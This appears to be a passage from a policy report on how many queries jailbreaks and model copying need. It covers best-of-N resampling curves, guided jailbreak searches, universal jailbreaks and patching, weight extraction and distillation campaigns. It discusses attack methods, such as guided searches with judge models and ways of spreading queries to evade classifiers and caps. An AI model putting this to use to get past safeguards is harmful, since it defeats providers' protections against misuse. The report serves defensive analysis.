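| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 2.1% | 15% | 85% |

Zhang and colleagues tried to extend three of these curves with a modified Beta model that included a group of requests with no chance of success, but the attempt failed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the model predicted 64.5% success at 1,000 tries, less than the 67% they had measured at 100. Some requests broke on nearly every try and many others only rarely, a pattern that a single Beta distribution cannot reproduce. They therefore drew no conclusions beyond 100 tries. Their fitting method was cruder than SABER's, so its failure does not show that SABER would have failed too, but it does show the risk of extrapolating from a model that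 doesn't match the existing data.

If some requests are unbreakable, the success curve eventually flattens, and raising the query cap further doesn't help the attacker. But 100 failures don't prove that a request is unbreakable. A request with a 3% chance of success per try still fails all 100 tries about one time in twenty, and one with a 0.1% chance does so nine times in ten.

### What safeguards do to the curve

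A safeguard can make every try less likely to succeed, or it can change how much repetition helps. If a safeguard divides every request's chance of success per try by ten, an attacker can undo this with ten times as many tries, so at large N it protects as many requests as a cap ten times lower. Using both the safeguard and the lower cap is equivalent to lowering the cap a hundredfold, which in the example with α = 0.4 leaves about 6.3 times as many requests unbroken. Lowering the exponent α would help more, because the benefit would grow with every further try.

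Hughes and colleagues' data contain a hint that this is possible. A version of Llama 3 trained with "circuit breakers", which disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content, had a slightly different slope from the ordinary version. The team member in the forum discussion expected classifiers on inputs and outputs to change the slope significantly, but had not yet tested this.

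Zhang and colleagues give examples of how much a single-try test can mislead. One defense paraphrases each request five times and takes a majority vote on the answers. Against the disguised requests on Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the attacker's success rate per try from 50% to 33%, but after 100 tries the attacker had still broken 93% of requests, compared with 95% without it.

Their tests of Meta's LlamaGuard-3, a safeguard classifier, show that repeating a query doesn't always give an attacker a new chance. A classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same text will block the hundredth copy of an input if it blocked the first. When the researchers repeatedly sent the same disguised version of each request, the classifier let 14 of the 100 requests through at least once. When they varied the letters of the original requests, it blocked 97% of individual tries but let 53 requests through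 at least once. Only 16 of those 53 produced a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, because the model's own safety training stopped most of the rest. Without the classifier, varied inputs produced harmful answers to 89% of requests.

SAGE lacks this advantage because the protected model decides whether a request is harmful in the same output as its answer, so each repeat can produce a new decision. When Zhang and colleagues removed the deliberate randomness from Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, the number of harmful requests that succeeded under SAGE fell from 59 to 16. Without any defense, it fell only from 96 to 83. They recommend a separate, deterministic check, but did not measure how much computing it would need or how many harmless requests it would refuse.

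The models in these experiments are old and small by current standards. The closest evidence for recent models comes from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which applied six fixed kinds of disguise to each of 7,826 harmful requests. Of the 46,956 tries against each model, 80 (0.17%) succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 (0.04%) on Claude Fable 5. Even if every success was on a different request, six tries broke only about 1% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. Guided searches did much better against the same models.

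These averages show that simple disguises now rarely work, but not how many requests would break after a thousand tries each. If every request on Opus 4.8 had the same 0.17% chance, 1,000 independent tries at each would break about 82% of them. If the successes all came from a few requests that always break, the figure would stay near 0.2% however many tries were made. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to send each request many times, as Hughes and colleagues did.

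### How judge errors inflate the result

Resampling also makes errors in judging answers matter more, because a single answer wrongly marked as harmful is enough to count the whole attack as a success. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly marks one answer in a thousand as harmful. The measured attack success rate would be about 10% at 100 tries, 63% at 1,000 and almost 100% at 10,000.

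In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each. A crude judge, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, marked all 50 requests as successful. A stricter judge, which also considered whether the answer was specific and convincing, counted 25. The answers included incoherent and irrelevant text. In the main benchmark, both judges had given the same undisguised requests a success rate of zero on this model, so the gap between the judges came entirely from repetition.

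Human checks suggest that some automated judges are usually wrong when they call an answer harmful. In an audit of 500 answers, Biroli found that people agreed with 14% of the "harmful" verdicts from one judge, IBM's Granite Guardian, and 79% of those from HarmBench's own classifier. The choice of judge also changes which requests look unbreakable, and with stricter judging, up to 43 of Biroli's 400 requests resisted all 10,000 tries. The log-normal model still predicted the curve well under each judge, so Granite Guardian's mistakes alone do not explain the dispute over the curve's shape.

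Requiring several judges to agree removes many false successes. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five models from different companies judged the answer harmful. In one guided search against Opus 4.8, 15.5% of the successes reported by the search's own judge met this standard.

Even an answer correctly judged a success may be of little use. Zhang and colleagues rechecked the successes against SAGE and counted only those that gave specific, usable instructions. The number of broken requests fell from 67 to 24 on Llama-3.1-8B, from 22 to 8 on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 15 to 1 on Gemma-2-9B. A provider worried about serious misuse should plan around the lower figures, which come from the same number of queries.

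Judge errors can also lower the measured success rate. Hughes and colleagues stopped working on a request once the automated judge reported a success. If a person later overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure, although more tries might have succeeded. They think this explains why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 appeared to level off. A real attacker also has to find a useful answer among thousands, but can keep going after a false positive.

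### A cap per request is not a cap per account

ASR@N allows N tries at each request, so testing 159 requests up to 10,000 times each could take 1.59 million queries. But providers limit the total number of queries an account can send, and the attacker decides how to divide that total among requests.

A monthly query limit constrains an attacker with many requests more than an attacker with one. An account on Anthropic's Start tier allows about 11,400 queries a month. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, an attacker who uses all of them on one randomly drawn request has a 96% chance of success. An attacker who wants answers to all 159 requests has about 71 tries for each, enough to break 70% of them. An attacker who drops each request once it breaks and uses the leftover tries on the rest can try the hardest requests up to about 250 times each and break about 81% of the 159.

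An attacker's success also depends on which requests they choose. Someone who would be satisfied with an answer to any of the 159 requests can try each once and, at an average success rate of 9%, expect about 14 successes. The limit mainly protects against the hardest requests, so it is useful against serious misuse only if the most dangerous requests are among them. Hughes and colleagues found that difficulty depends partly on the request itself. The same requests tended to be hard across models from different developers, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

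A provider could instead limit the number of tries at each request, stopping an account after, say, ten failed versions of the same question. That would work against someone who spends thousands of queries on one goal, and it wouldn't affect most other customers. But the provider has to recognize that the versions ask the same question. When Zhang and colleagues used simple text cleaning to standardize capital letters, spacing and special characters in 100 altered versions of each request, all 100 remained distinct. A limit per request would need software that compares the meaning of queries, and an attacker could still reset the count with a new account.

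## How many queries a guided search for a jailbreak needs

Guided searches can need far fewer queries than best-of-N sampling, because the attacker learns from each answer. Researchers report averages of about 8 to 35 calls per success against models that rely mainly on safety training. Tests of the strongest safeguard classifiers have found one universal jailbreak or none in hundreds of thousands of tries. A query limit therefore does almost nothing to protect models that rely mainly on safety training, but it may help a lot when combined with the strongest classifiers.

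### Why feedback saves queries

A combination lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 settings. Someone who learns only whether the lock has opened will need about 5,000 tries on average. If each dial clicked at the right digit, this feedback on partial progress would let them solve the dials one at a time, in at most 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40 tries.

Language models give this kind of feedback because they answer in text. A refusal, a vague answer and a nearly complete answer are all failures, but an attacker can refine the prompts that came closest to succeeding. Usually a judge model scores each answer and a helper model writes the next prompt. The attacker can run both on their own hardware, where the target's provider can't count the calls or charge for them.

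An attacker can therefore make up for a small query budget by spending more on these other models. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared four guided searches, giving each the same helper and ten queries per request. Their average success rates on five small open models ranged from 59% to 84%. The best search used a judge that scored several qualities of each answer separately, but it also chose its next step differently from the others. With a weaker helper, its success rate on one model fell from 86% to 78%, while the runner-up's fell from 76% to 32%.

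Feedback also helps an attacker choose among jailbreaks that are already public. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) uses a bandit algorithm, which tries one jailbreak at a time and increasingly favors those that have worked. Testing all 70 jailbreaks on all 9,036 practice requests would have taken about 630,000 queries, while trying one jailbreak per request takes 9,036. The attacker can then apply what the algorithm has learned to new requests. This approach reached average success rates as high as 97% across 15 open-weight models.

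A classifier reveals much less, often only whether it blocked the query. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and a predictable verdict carries less. If a classifier blocks 999 of every 1,000 tries, the average verdict carries about 0.011 bits, so the attacker learns almost nothing from most queries. Hiding the verdict as well would be hard on legitimate customers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company notifies users when it passes a blocked Fable 5 request to a weaker model. Without the notice, a customer whose harmless request was blocked by mistake wouldn't know why the answer was worse.

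### Models that rely mainly on safety training

The lowest published query counts come from *Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, January 2026), which compared several guided searches on up to eleven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The test set of 520 requests covers cybercrime, threats and other illegal instructions. Anthropic built its classifiers of that period mainly to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so for Claude the results mostly reflect safety training. Each row below is one search method, and the last column gives its success rate with Meta's LlamaGuard-3 classifier added.

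| Average calls per success | Success rate | Success rate with LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 35.3 | 47% | 13% |
| 26.4 | 65% | 29% |
| 11.7 | 82% | 51% |
| 9.5 | 92% | 62% |
| 7.9 | 95% | 69% |

The methods that used the fewest calls also succeeded most often. Even on Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, the best method succeeded on 61% of the requests.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues count calls to the target and to any helper model, but not calls to the judge. A provider's rate limit applies only to calls to the target, so a search that uses a helper would take up less of an account's allowance than the table suggests.

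The averages also leave out failed searches. One method needed 52.7 calls per success on GPT-5.1 and only 28.7 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, as if Claude were the easier target. But it broke 49% of the requests on GPT-5.1 and 8.4% on Claude, where the few successes probably came from the easiest requests. Let *s* be the share of searches that succeed, *q* the average number of calls in a successful search, and *m* the number of calls after which the attacker gives up. Each success comes with (1 − *s*)/*s* failures, so its full cost in calls is

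$$q+\frac{1-s}{s}\,m$$

If the attacker gave up after 60 calls, each success on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would really cost about 680 calls.

Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the budget in advance, counting only queries to the target, and reporting how many requests their search succeeds on within it. On Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the search succeeded on 14% of 100 requests with five queries each, 19% with ten and 31% with forty. On the five open models, going from ten queries to forty raised average success only from 84% to 87%. A cap of ten queries per request would therefore have noticeably protected Haiku but hardly helped the open models.

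Extra queries became less effective against Haiku about as quickly as they do in best-of-N sampling. Fitting the power law used by Hughes and colleagues to the results at five and forty queries gives an exponent of about 0.25, compared with 0.28 for best-of-N sampling on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the trend continued, 320 queries per request would jailbreak Haiku on about half of the requests. That is a guess from two data points, and Tan and colleagues did not test the largest Claude models.

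Attackers who want better answers need more queries. When Tan and colleagues required a higher score from the judge before ending the search, the average on the open models rose from 8.9 queries to 13.0, and the success rate rose from 88% to 91%. Raising the required score again increased the average to 22.3 queries and produced no further successes.

All these searches fit easily within an ordinary customer's allowance. A Start account can make 11,400 queries a month, enough for more than 1,400 jailbreaks at about eight queries per success. Query limits can't protect a model this easy to break unless they are so low that the model is of little use to anyone.

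### Models behind safeguard classifiers

General-purpose classifiers help, but not enough to change this conclusion. LlamaGuard-3 cut the success rate of the best method in the table from 95% to 69%. Tan and colleagues found a larger effect on one small open model, where the same classifier cut their search's success rate from 86% to 47% when it checked inputs and to 28% when it checked outputs. An output filter built on their own judge cut it to 1%. But they applied the filters only to the final result of each search. A real attacker would face the filter on every query and could adapt to it.

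Classifiers built for a few very dangerous subjects have held up much better. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break its first classifiers, which guarded a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had a week to find a single jailbreak that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people got past at least one question, together spending about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. In total, 13,960 users tried, in more than 800,000 chats.

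The 300,000 queries came from 339 participants, who averaged about 885 interactions each over roughly eleven hours, so one attacker would not necessarily need that many. A Start account could easily have handled a typical participant's queries in a month, and a cap that ordinary customers would accept would have made little difference to that participant. Nearly all participants failed anyway, and the system was protected mainly because few people had the skill or luck to break it.

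The challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. Prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 drew in many people who had no harmful purpose, and few real attackers could get so much help.

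In an earlier, invitation-only test, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months on ten questions, and none found a universal jailbreak. The prototype they attacked was hard to break partly because it refused so many queries, including too many harmless ones to be practical.

Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse fewer harmless queries and had the lowest attack success rate of any approach the company had tested. Testers spent 1,700 hours on the 198,000 attempts mentioned earlier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that no attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. Even a jailbreak that gets through may produce poor answers. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks cut the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, from 74% to as low as 32%.

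Programs can make more attempts than people. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 post by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the automated search by Davies and colleagues took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Both searches ran on accounts exempt from bans.

Skilled people may need far fewer queries. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker says that jailbreaking one model took the team about five hours for biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. At the pace of Anthropic's public challenge, about 80 interactions an hour, that is roughly 400 queries for biology and 14 for the rest. This conversion is crude because professional testers may also run automated tools, but it suggests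 that a query limit would have to be much lower to stop an expert than the totals from mass challenges and automated searches imply. However, the UK government reported that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase.

Differences between providers are at least as large. FAR.AI tested fixed combinations of known techniques, which don't change in response to the model's answers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five dangerous fields. They tried 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester:

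| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

On Grok, about one in 16 random combinations was universal, compared with three in four of the expert's. The expert relied on feedback from earlier attacks on other models, so much of the search was done before the first query to Grok. Where the testers found nothing, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker using the same tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000. That estimate doesn't cover guided searches, which Timm and colleagues left out because of their expense. They say that such searches can be especially effective against the best-defended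 models.

### Paying once for a universal jailbreak

A guided search for an answer to one request has to start again for the next. The search for a universal jailbreak, by contrast, is a fixed cost, so its cost per answer falls as people reuse the jailbreak. If the search takes *F* queries and people eventually get *n* answers from the jailbreak, at about one query each, the average number of queries per answer is

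$$\frac{F}{n}+1$$

Suppose a search takes 300,000 queries, and whoever finds the jailbreak shares it with a thousand people who each want 50 answers. Averaged over those 50,000 answers, the search adds only six queries per answer. At a limit of 100 queries a day, the search would take a single account more than eight years, but anyone with the finished jailbreak could get all 50 answers in an afternoon.

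A per-user query cap protects best against people who have to search for their own jailbreaks, but it offers almost no protection once someone publishes or sells a universal one.

The fixed cost of finding a jailbreak includes labor as well as queries. UK AISI says that a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce its automated search, even with the institute's help. For an attack like that, salaries could easily cost more than the few hundred dollars spent on queries, and a query limit doesn't increase the salary cost.

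### How patching limits reuse

The search takes a fixed number of queries, so a provider can raise the number per answer by blocking the jailbreak soon after people start to use it. Suppose that in the example above, people get 1,000 answers a day. If the jailbreak works for 50 days, the search adds six queries to each answer. If the provider blocks it after five days, the search adds 60. Blocking it early may also cut off someone partway through a long project, which matters if doing harm takes more than one or two answers.

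The clearest recent case of a quick fix involves Fable 5. Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On June 12, 2026, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for everyone. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

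Eighteen days is fast for retraining and testing a safeguard, but Anthropic was under unusual pressure because its best model was off the market. The suspension also kept anyone from using the bypass during those 18 days, which attackers could normally have done. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic considered the bypass minor and said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. For the most severe jailbreaks, the company promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

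OpenAI also uses reported jailbreaks to improve its safeguards. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI tested its improved monitoring against the universal jailbreaks the institute had found. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI runs regression tests to check that the model resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing.

Blocking one jailbreak may leave similar ones working. According to the security website Penligent, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 system card that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI mitigated the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Timm and colleagues expect providers to block exact copies of widely circulated jailbreaks, but found that the underlying techniques often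 still worked in new forms.

How many extra queries a patch forces on an attacker therefore depends on how hard the next jailbreak is to find. If a small variation restores access after 3,000 queries instead of 300,000, searching adds less than one query per answer at the rate in the example, even with a new patch every five days. A patch that defeats the whole family of techniques forces the attacker to make about as many queries as the original search took.

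Some providers seem to be closing off whole families of jailbreaks from one release to the next. The bug-bounty company 0DIN runs its catalog of known jailbreaks against each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension of Fable 5 cut the last test short, so the true number may be higher, but a fall from 91 to 11 is large. Grok's record is mixed. In the expert-guided tests by Timm and colleagues, the number of universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields the number stayed about the same or rose.

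A provider also has to learn about a jailbreak before it can respond. Sharing a jailbreak with thousands of people lets them all benefit from one search, but makes it more likely that somebody reports it or that the provider notices it in use. An attacker who keeps it private is the only one to benefit from the search, but may be able to use the jailbreak for much longer.

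## How many queries it takes to copy a model

Copying a model can take from a few hundred queries to more than a billion, depending on how exact a copy the attacker wants and what they start with. Researchers have recovered exact weights only from simple models and from the last layer of older language models. Distillers aim only for similar behavior, and they save most of the work by starting with a student model that is already capable.

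### Recovering the exact weights

Suppose a model takes two numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results to a constant. An attacker sends the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and gets back 3, 5 and 2. The first answer is the constant, 3. The second is the constant plus the first weight, so that weight is 2. The third is the constant plus the second weight, so that weight is −1. This is the earlier method of recovering *d* weights and a constant with *d* + 1 queries. The attacker would learn nothing new from more queries.

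Prediction services often return a probability instead of a weighted sum, but this hardly helps. In logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, the probability *y* is

$$y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{y}{1-y}=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$$

where **x** is the list of inputs, **w** the list of weights and *b* the constant. The attacker converts each probability with the second formula and again has *d* + 1 simple equations. Random inputs almost always work as well as carefully chosen ones.

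Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models they had trained on Amazon's machine learning service. They copied one with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in two and a half minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every test input. Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of branching tests, can't be copied by solving equations, as these models were. But another service, BigML, returned confidence values that helped the researchers tell the branches apart, and they copied one tree with 1,150 queries and another with 4,013.

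No reasonable query limit would have stopped these attacks, because an ordinary business could easily need a few thousand predictions. The attacks were also cheap. Google then charged a minimum of 50 cents per thousand predictions of this kind, so the largest of the four would have cost about $2. Returning only the predicted label, without a probability, was more effective. It forced the attacker to send up to 100 times as many queries for some types of model, but the copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

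A large language model is too big and too nonlinear for this approach, but its last layer is simple. That layer turns *h* internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine which token is likely to come next. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered this layer from two OpenAI models, with the company's permission. Every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same *h* basic lists, so once an attacker has *h* independent lists, each new one is a combination of those they already have. The attacker can therefore find *h*, the model's width, by counting the independent lists. The lists also reveal the layer's weights, except for an unknown mixing of its *h* inputs.

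The attack took millions of queries because OpenAI's API returned only the five highest scores per query. Customers could push tokens of their choice into the top five, but one of the five had to serve as a reference, so each query revealed four new scores. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one complete list of scores takes 12,500 queries, and 1,024 lists take 12.8 million.

| OpenAI model | Width | Queries to find the width | Cost | Queries to recover the layer | Cost |
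|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | under 20 million | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | under 40 million | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | under 400 million | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | under 400 million | $8,000 (estimate) |

The queries were cheap because each was only a few tokens long. But 400 million queries would take four weeks at 10,000 a minute, so a rate limit would have been a bigger obstacle than the price.

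OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The attack had cost about a tenth as much when a customer could both adjust the scores and see them. Carlini and colleagues also considered capping score-adjusting queries for each prompt, but thought this had serious drawbacks, because the provider would have to track every user's queries and pool them across accounts, at some risk to privacy.

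The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer, and that layer has no immediate practical use on its own. Anyone who wants a working copy of a large language model therefore has to train another model to imitate it.

### How a student improves with more answers

A student model improves as the distiller collects more answers from the teacher, but each additional answer helps less. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller can obtain and how much compute they have for training.

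Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured this relationship with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They judged each model by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts real text better. For ordinary training, without a teacher, the loss follows

$$L(N,D)=E+\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

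where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are positive constants. The researchers expected a similar power law for distillation from a given teacher, with *N* as the student's size and *D* as the number of tokens it learns from.

A query limit affects only the term with *D*. With illustrative values of β = 0.3 and γ = 1, this term doubles if the distiller gets a tenth as many tokens and quadruples if they get a hundredth as many. A provider therefore has to cut a distiller's data drastically to make the student much worse. The term with *N* doesn't depend on the data, so a small student eventually stops improving however many answers it gets.

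Busbridge and colleagues found that students learn more efficiently from distillation than from ordinary training only up to a certain amount of data and compute, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that, ordinary training does at least as well. They also found that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, because the student becomes less able to match it.

Their students had an advantage over anyone copying a model through an API. For each token, they learned from the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, whereas an API customer usually sees only the token the model chose. Even so, training a student from scratch takes a lot of data, since small models with reasonable abilities need many trillions of tokens. At 1,000 tokens per answer, a single trillion would take a billion queries and cost $40 million in output tokens at the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

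Distillers avoid most of these queries by fine-tuning, which means taking a model that has already learned language and facts from ordinary text and training it further on the teacher's answers.

### From 1,000 examples to 800,000

Fine-tuning can work with very little data. "s1: Simple test-time scaling" (2025) fine-tuned an existing model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, with reasoning traces and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The resulting model, s1, did well at competition mathematics. The original model was already good at mathematics, so the examples probably trained it mainly to reason longer before answering.

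Those 1,000 examples took far more than 1,000 queries. The team first collected Gemini's answers to about 59,000 questions, then chose a small set that was difficult, varied and well formatted. A distiller who already had a good list of questions could have used fewer queries, but the team chose its examples partly by features of the answers, such as the length of Gemini's reasoning.

DeepSeek used far more examples to distill its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) reports that the company generated about 800,000 worked solutions and filtered them for correctness and readability. It then fine-tuned six open models on them, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, without reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). The solutions included false starts and corrections, so the models could learn to recover from mistakes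 as well as reach answers.

The larger set could teach reasoning across many more kinds of problem. Neither set could supply the broad factual knowledge that a model gains from trillions of tokens of ordinary text. Worked solutions also give a student little practice in using tools, which requires it to run a program, read the error message and decide what to do next. A distiller who wants to copy that skill needs records of the teacher doing such tasks, and each step may take a separate query.

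In June 2026, Griot, Scotti and Abraham used a number between these two, training students on about 283,000 correct reasoning traces from each of two teachers. They shortened the traces to between 9% and 21% of their original length before training. Training then took less compute, but the number of queries stayed the same because the teachers had already generated the full traces.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades the student's own attempts, so the method requires access to the teacher throughout training. Alibaba's Qwen team found that one of its Qwen3 students scored 74.4% on a 2024 mathematics exam with this method, compared with 55.0% after training only on the teacher's finished answers. The team owned both models, so it faced no API limits. Someone using a rival's model would need new queries for each round of attempts, so a query cap would hinder them more than it would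 someone training on a stored set of answers.

### What the known campaigns collected

Companies accused of illicit distillation have collected far more data than these experiments used. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed campaigns against Claude to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives higher figures for two of them and adds Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi.

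| Company | Period | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | disclosed in February 2026 | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot | disclosed in February 2026 | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | disclosed in February 2026 | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | conversations and coding sessions |
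| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | reasoning traces, answers to its own customers' requests |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | reasoning traces, grading and cleaning training data |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | reasoning traces, answers to its own customers' coding requests |

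Another widely reported figure for Alibaba is 28.8 million exchanges. It comes from a letter Anthropic sent to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on June 10, as reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Anthropic called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (AsiaOne, 2026). The count runs from April 22 to June 5 (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*), so it overlaps with the 151 million exchanges from May to July, and adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

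Google's published figure for Gemini is much smaller. In February 2026 the company described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning.

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, it would have taken about six and a half hours to make 800,000 exchanges, the number of examples used to train R1's distilled models. But not every exchange produces a new training example. Most of the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Zhipu cleaned up material Zhipu had already collected. Another company used more than 12,000 requests to test which techniques would extract Claude's reasoning. A long coding task may also take dozens of exchanges to produce one example.

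Several of the companies got prompts from their own customers. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customer requests to Claude and kept answers for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. Xiaomi saved its users' conversations with its own models and replayed them through Claude. A company with many customers can therefore get a steady supply of realistic prompts, although Libon and colleagues expected distillers to run short of useful ones.

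A distiller can also obtain answers without sending any queries. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought data vendors' records of other people's exchanges with Claude. A query cap on SenseTime's accounts would not have affected these purchases.

Distillers also have reason to start collecting outputs again whenever a better teacher model appears. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The number of queries a distiller can make while a model is worth copying is therefore more informative than its lifetime total of queries.

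Safeguards against misuse can affect which skills a distiller copies. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable 5, but gave up after the model's safeguards interfered. Its researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and to another US company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

### How much distillation explains

The size of a campaign shows how much a company wanted the data, but not how much the data improved its models. Anthropic said in February that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It argued that their progress is therefore not evidence that US export controls on chips have failed. Anthropic has long supported those controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong.

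The NSA, CISA and FBI cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence for their stronger claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. Their account of DeepSeek contains inconsistent dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, so neither can have helped train the original R1, which came out that January. They may have contributed to later DeepSeek models.

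DeepSeek has denied the narrower accusation that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It told *Nature*'s reviewers this when it published its R1 research there in September 2025. It acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. The denial came before Anthropic's accusations and doesn't cover them.

Outside analysts also disagree. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that engineering alone does not explain China's apparent gains in efficiency. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says that distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower". This is a weaker claim than the agencies make, because a company can catch up faster by copying and still do most of the work itself. But the investor Kevin Xu and the essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, both discussed earlier, question whether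 Chinese companies depend on copying to make progress.

Anthropic's February count of 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek fits the skeptics' view, since it is less than a fifth of the number of examples that DeepSeek generated from its own model for the models distilled from R1. The July count is harder to dismiss because it is about 80 times as large and covers only two weeks. Both counts come from Anthropic, but the US agencies name most of the same companies.

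Anthropic also reports that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns harvested. A student model could also improve in biology or cybersecurity when the exchanges contained little about either. Anthropic did not say how many exchanges it used or how large the gains were, but the result suggests that an attacker could collect much less data than these campaigns did and still train a useful student.

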